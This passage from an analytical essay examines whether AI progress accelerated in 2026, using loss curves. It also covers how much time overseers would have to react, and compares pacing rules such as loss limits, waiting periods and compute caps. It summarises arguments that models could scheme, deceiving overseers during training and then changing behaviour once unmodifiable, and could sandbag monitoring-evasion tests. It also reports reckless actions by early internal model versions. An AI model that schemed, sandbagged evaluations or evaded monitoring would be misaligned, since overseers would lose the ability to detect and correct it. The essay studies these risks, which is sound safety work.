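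The philosopher Toby Ord raised a broader worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out code to test on, but Mowshowitz doubts that the small sample explains the curve. It makes each value less exact, but OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard passage affects them all. Random error would also be more likely to scatter the points than to lower five releases in a row.

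Ord also objected that newer models train with more emphasis on code, which could improve their predictions of OpenAI's codebase more than of other text. Ivanov measured loss separately on code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection, all from after the models' training data ended. The three measures correlated strongly, and the main result hardly changed between them. This weakens the objection, although a company's own code could still be a special case.

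None of these measurement problems alone would produce the drop from 0.871 to 0.761 if the true trend were flat. But they could make the slope ratio several times too large, because the earlier slope is so close to zero. The evidence that loss improved in 2026 is much stronger than the evidence that it improved seven times as fast as before.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. METR then updated its analysis, and Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. No one has established that the two curves share a breakpoint. The companies used different test data, so a loss of 0.8 on one curve doesn't correspond to 0.8 on the other.

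Anthropic's curve makes a pure measurement error less likely, since a quirk of OpenAI's test code or tokenizer would not affect another company's models. It also fits gw's account, because a company that had not stalled would have less to catch up on, so its curve should bend less. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss began to fall faster at all. More computing power, new algorithms or help from AI could have affected both companies.

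Loss and Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, also give different dates for the company's acceleration. METR placed the AECI's break in October 2025, before the year in which loss appears to have started falling faster. This order fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI, because such training raises benchmark scores but hardly changes loss. The faster fall in loss would need a separate cause.

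Kaplan's article also bears on whether that cause was compute. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 training operations, and Kaplan says that public estimates of training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has contributed more than anything else to the growth of capabilities in recent years, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for the research that produces better algorithms. Outsiders who relied on the public estimates will have attributed some gains to compute that actually came from algorithms. If the estimates were furthest off for the newest models, Anthropic's loss would fall more steeply when plotted against true training compute than against the public estimates.

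## The time overseers have to react

The faster pace of progress in 2026 leaves less time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the ability itself. How much less depends on what people need the time for. A legislature may take years to pass a law, while a testing team mostly needs a finished model to test. The same issue arises in the argument that AI models could begin to deceive their overseers when their capability rises sharply, because the best-known versions of that argument place the sharp change on different axes.

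### Where the sharp change occurs

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "deceptive alignment". It gives three conditions under which a model that has acquired its own goal during training would deceive its developers. The goal must extend beyond the next parameter update, the model must understand that training selects for a different goal, and it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Such a model serves its own goal best by doing what training rewards until that threat ends.

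In this argument, the time axis is training steps. Early on, a model with the wrong goal makes visible mistakes, and training corrects them. Once the model understands what training selects for, the mistakes stop and an overseer would see its behaviour improve, although its goal is still wrong. Its behaviour changes again when it concludes that nobody can modify it any more, perhaps after its release. That second change could happen within a day, even if the model's understanding had grown gradually over years.

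In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects a "sharp left turn", in which some team eventually builds an AI whose skills extend far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, while its good behaviour fails to extend with them. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people went on to build rockets, which nobody had been selected for, and to invent contraception. "Sharp" describes the step from one AI system to a much more general one, so model generations are the closest time axis, though Soares doesn't say how many generations or days the step would take. The AI need not have deceived anyone beforehand, because its alignment may have been too shallow to last.

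*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines deception in more detail. A schemer must understand its own situation, care about what happens after the period over which training rewards it, and conclude that scoring well now will help it gain power later. A model might acquire long-term goals first and start scheming once it understands that it is in training, or it might understand this first, after which training could push it towards a goal that makes scheming worthwhile. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed models sophisticated enough to scheme. Time is again measured in training steps, and the last condition to develop could do so during one run even if the others took several generations of models.

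None of these arguments requires a bend in a chart of capability against calendar time, so a smooth index can't refute them, and a jump in the index does little to confirm them. Calendar data are useful instead for estimating how long people would have to respond.

### From points to months

The *reaction window* is the time between the first usable warning of a dangerous capability and its arrival. If progress is steady,

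reaction window = capability gap between warning and danger ÷ progress per year.

Suppose a warning appears 10 index points before the danger. Overseers would have eight months to react at 15 points a year, Anthropic's pace until October 2025, and about four months at its later pace of 29 points a year.

A planner who assumes a constant pace can overestimate how long overseers have to react. If the warning comes ten points before the danger level, when progress is 15 points a year, and the pace rises to 29 halfway across that gap, the first five points take four months and the last five take about two. Overseers then have about six months instead of the eight the planner expected.

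Doubts about the units of these indices matter less here than they did for measuring acceleration. The window is the difference between two dates on a trend, so rescaling the index and its trend together changes neither the window nor the number of years ahead of trend. The main uncertainty is the size of the gap between warning and scheming, because nobody knows at what score a model would begin to scheme, or whether any usable warning would come first.

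### How many models fall inside the gap

Two developers can have the same four-month window but very different chances to learn from it. The table assumes progress of 29 points a year and a gap of 10 points.

| Points between successive models | Months between models | Models that land inside the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 3 or 4 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 1 or 2 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 0 or 1 |

Suppose the warning level is 10 points below the dangerous level. If each new model scores six points more than the last, testers can always examine at least one model between the two levels. If each scores 12 points more, a developer has a one-in-six chance of skipping the gap entirely, assuming the first model is equally likely to land anywhere. A model that does land in the gap may still be close to the dangerous level. Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points more than Claude Opus 4.6, and steps of that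 size would put at least one model in the gap, but not necessarily two.

Smaller steps help only if testers finish with one model before the developer trains the next. Testers have about five weeks per model in the first row and five months in the last.

### Four clocks

Overseers can measure the same 10-point gap in calendar time, model generations, training steps or research work. The table shows how the length of the gap changes on each measure when progress speeds up from 15 to 29 points a year. It assumes that successive models are six points apart and that AI assistance roughly triples the output of safety research at the faster pace.

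| Clock | What it limits | At 15 points a year | At 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Laws and institutions | 8 months | 4 months |
| Model generations | Tests of finished models | 1 or 2 models | 1 or 2 models |
| Training steps | Checks within a run | As many checks as the developer schedules | The same |
| Research work | New methods of oversight | 8 months | 13 months at the old rate |

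Overseers' window to react halves if measured in calendar time, stays the same if measured in number of models, and grows if measured in research. People who accept the same measurements can therefore disagree about whether overseers are losing time.

Calendar time is the least flexible of the four. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that AI already moves too fast for institutions and may soon move too fast for its own developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland concludes that this much slowdown probably requires an international agreement, because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. If many years are needed, four months and eight months are both far too short, and that shortfall matters more than the doubling of Anthropic's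 pace.

Training steps are the relevant time axis for changes that happen within a run. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that a model's loss across a whole body of text fell smoothly during training, while its loss on individual passages suddenly rose or fell. In the small Pythia models described earlier, an ability appeared within about 0.7% of a run, which would be about 17 hours of a 100-day run. A developer who tested the model once a week would usually test it before and after such a change but not during it. We don't know whether the abilities needed for scheming would appear this quickly in a much larger model. If they did, neither a calendar chart nor a list of released models could show it.

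The research clock depends on how much AI helps the people who study oversight. Cotra compares Anthropic's researchers to people in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, but the comparison describes only their labour. By Cotra's formula, ten times the labour with the same compute gives about 3.2 times the output, so four calendar months would yield 13 months of research at the old rate. If the pace doubles, safety researchers need to become only about 1.9 times as productive overall to lose no time on this clock.

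They may not get even that, because ordinary capability research has clear scores to improve, while it is often hard to tell whether a new oversight method works. Lifland doubts that developers would be only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even if they used AI to speed up safety research. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and expects AI to be among the best defences against other AI. When the concern is scheming, though, the AI assistants may themselves be the models under suspicion, so people would have to check their work, which takes calendar time.

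### Internal use comes first

Charts of AI progress normally date a model by its public release, but the company's staff start using it earlier. Wide internal use of Mythos Preview began six weeks before the announcement.

The delay matters more when progress is fast. If outsiders learn of a warning six weeks after the company could have seen it, they lose about a sixth of an eight-month window and a third of a four-month one. They also have to estimate the frontier from old models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's data, the company had three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

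A scheming model could also do harm before its release, because employees give it access to the company's code and computers. Anthropic wanted assurance that Mythos Preview would not damage internal systems, so it held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, the first time it had done so. The review came at the right stage, but one day is very short for detecting a scheming model that is trying to pass. If a law required tests only before public release, those tests would come after this danger had begun.

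### Rules that count compute, months or speed

The trigger for a safety rule determines the axis along which progress is checked. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, used both compute and time. The company would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. A revision in October 2024 kept the fourfold step but extended the interval to six months.

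A fourfold increase in effective compute is 0.6 orders of magnitude. At the industry pace of 1.4 orders a year, the compute rule would require a test about every five months, so the three-month rule would come first. If the pace doubled, the compute rule would require a test every two and a half months and would come first. The original pair of rules therefore worked whether progress was slow or fast. By the estimates given earlier, a fourfold increase is also worth about 5.6 points on Epoch AI's index, so at least one test would fall inside a 10-point gap. The compute rule's weakness is that developers have to estimate effective compute, and later training can add large gains without a comparable increase in effective compute.

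Laws have mostly used raw training compute as their metric. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that new laws assumed larger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Caputo also suggested that pretraining might be hitting a wall, but OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster than ever in 2026. The warning about the laws has held up better, since California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer.

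Anthropic's current policy, in force since July 2026, includes a threshold for the speed of progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up is plausibly due to AI doing the research rather than to more compute or other inputs. Anthropic said in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

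The time overseers have to react is the capability gap divided by the pace of progress, and a speed threshold tracks the pace. Doubling the pace halves the time, however large the gap, so any response plan written for the old pace needs revising. But measuring a rate takes several models over many months, while one model is enough to measure a level. METR estimated Anthropic's faster slope from a year of results, and progress at that slope would cross a 10-point gap almost three times in a year. The words "or expect" help because they allow Anthropic to act on a forecast.

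The measurements are also uncertain, since METR's confidence interval for the slope ratio extends well above and below two. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic sped up because it adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, the first condition could hold without the second, but overseers would have just as little calendar time to react. The cause matters for predicting whether the pace will keep rising, but overseers who already have half the time should change their plans without waiting for the cause to be settled.

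### A limit set by loss

Pachocki's proposal sets limits by level instead of speed. In the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, doesn't know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. Pachocki also expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to notice more often that they are being tested. Pachocki therefore proposes that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

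OpenAI's unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured since February, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the 2022 to 2025 pace, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half. An outsider who used the recent pace but knew only the released GPT-6.2 Astra, with a loss of 0.761, would estimate nearly five months to reach 0.70, about twice as long as OpenAI would need.

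If companies kept to such a limit, they would not have to guess how long they had to react. They would stop at the limit until the milestone was met, so a slow response could not come too late. This is an advantage over testing every few months, but it depends on loss being a good guide to the danger.

Kaplan argues that loss tends to show the least a model can do, but not the most. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

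Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the limit by changing training in ways that raise the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on any text containing one, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice that, but there are probably subtler versions. Honest companies would also need a common unit for loss. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models seem closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that this is easy to adjust for.

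The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models misaligned. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. The objection is relevant to scheming because a rule meant to give overseers more time could encourage the kind of training that most needs oversight.

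Larsen and colleagues share much of this criticism. They think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, the danger could arrive without any fall in loss. They favour the limit anyway, as a first standard that others could amend, because an incomplete rule can still slow progress. Pachocki had also named some of the problems, including gains made outside pretraining, the difficulty of comparing companies, and the unknown floor of the loss curve.

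Larsen and colleagues worry more about what happens when a limit ends. If researchers keep finding better algorithms while the limit prevents their use, the improvements pile up. At the sixfold yearly pace estimated earlier, a year's backlog is 0.8 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or about 7.5 points on Epoch AI's index. A company that used the whole backlog in its next model would cross three-quarters of a 10-point gap in one step, so the limit would have turned smooth progress into a jump. Lifting the limit gradually, or also restricting research on algorithms, would avoid this.

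### Kaplan's alternative and rules based on waiting

Kaplan would keep publishing loss but add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results, including those for models that outsiders can't use. On the acceleration of research, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how much of the company's research AI carries out, how the company oversees AI agents, and how it uses compute.

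Of these measures, the test of evasion comes closest to measuring the ability that matters for scheming, but it is also the one a schemer would have most reason to fail on purpose. Loss is probably harder for a model to fake, because developers calculate it from the probability of every token, usually before they train the model to act as an assistant. Using both makes sense because their weaknesses differ.

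These measures could accompany a waiting period that Amodei has proposed. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei suggests a law requiring 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

If a new model arrives every two and a half months, as in the six-point example, a 14-day wait is less than a fifth of the interval between models. A 90-day wait would be longer than the interval, so researchers would always work with the previous generation. Progress would continue in either case, because staff could still use older models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, counts in generations and finds the offer hopelessly small. If six more generations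 separate today's models from extremely dangerous ones, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the 14-day waits add up to only 12 weeks.

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare three ways to limit AI's role in AI research. A lag allows only models that are at least some number of months old, a freeze allows only models below a fixed level of capability, and a cap limits the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. A lag has more effect when progress is fast. A two-month lag keeps the research assistants 2.5 points behind the frontier at 15 points a year and almost five points behind at 29. A compute cap slows research immediately, whatever the current pace, so elifland and romeo would ideally combine it with a lag or freeze.

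In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They consider this too little to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to prepare a more lasting policy. The estimate depends heavily on how much compute research needs, which forecasters of automated research disagree about. If AI researchers could make up for scarce compute with better ideas, the delay would be shorter.

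### Whether smooth progress helps

Smooth progress makes forecasts easier and lets people learn from the failures of weaker models. If dangerous abilities grow gradually, some model will misbehave clumsily before any model does so competently. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview describes a few reckless actions by early internal versions, which gave the company an early warning to study before it built a stronger model. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, but said its methods could easily prove inadequate for much more advanced systems.

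Even when progress is predictable, overseers need warning early enough to act on it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up, which would be unnecessary if predictability were enough. In computer security, people can know that attackers will improve and still lack the staff to respond. A security worker commenting on Wiblin's *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* describes how automation shortens the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, leaving overstretched teams less time to detect an attack. This can cause serious harm even if AI can't break into every system.

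Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, also argues that a straight line on a benchmark chart doesn't rule out a large jump in practical effects. Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser rose from 25 in January 2026 to 423 in April. Wiblin attributes the increase partly to Mythos Preview and partly to the software built around the models. In the Firefox tests described earlier, the number of fully working exploits rose from two with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview. But Wiblin regrets having said that the model could break into almost any computer on Earth, an example of how a dramatic increase on one task can make people overestimate a model's general ability.

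Averages can hide such an increase. Suppose an index is the plain average of 100 abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and one of them is the ability to evade monitoring. If that score jumps from 0 to 90 in one generation, it adds only 0.9 points to the index, which is well within the error of the indices discussed here. An analyst would see a smooth trend and correctly report no discontinuity in overall capability. A separate test of evasion would show the jump if the model performed as well as it could.
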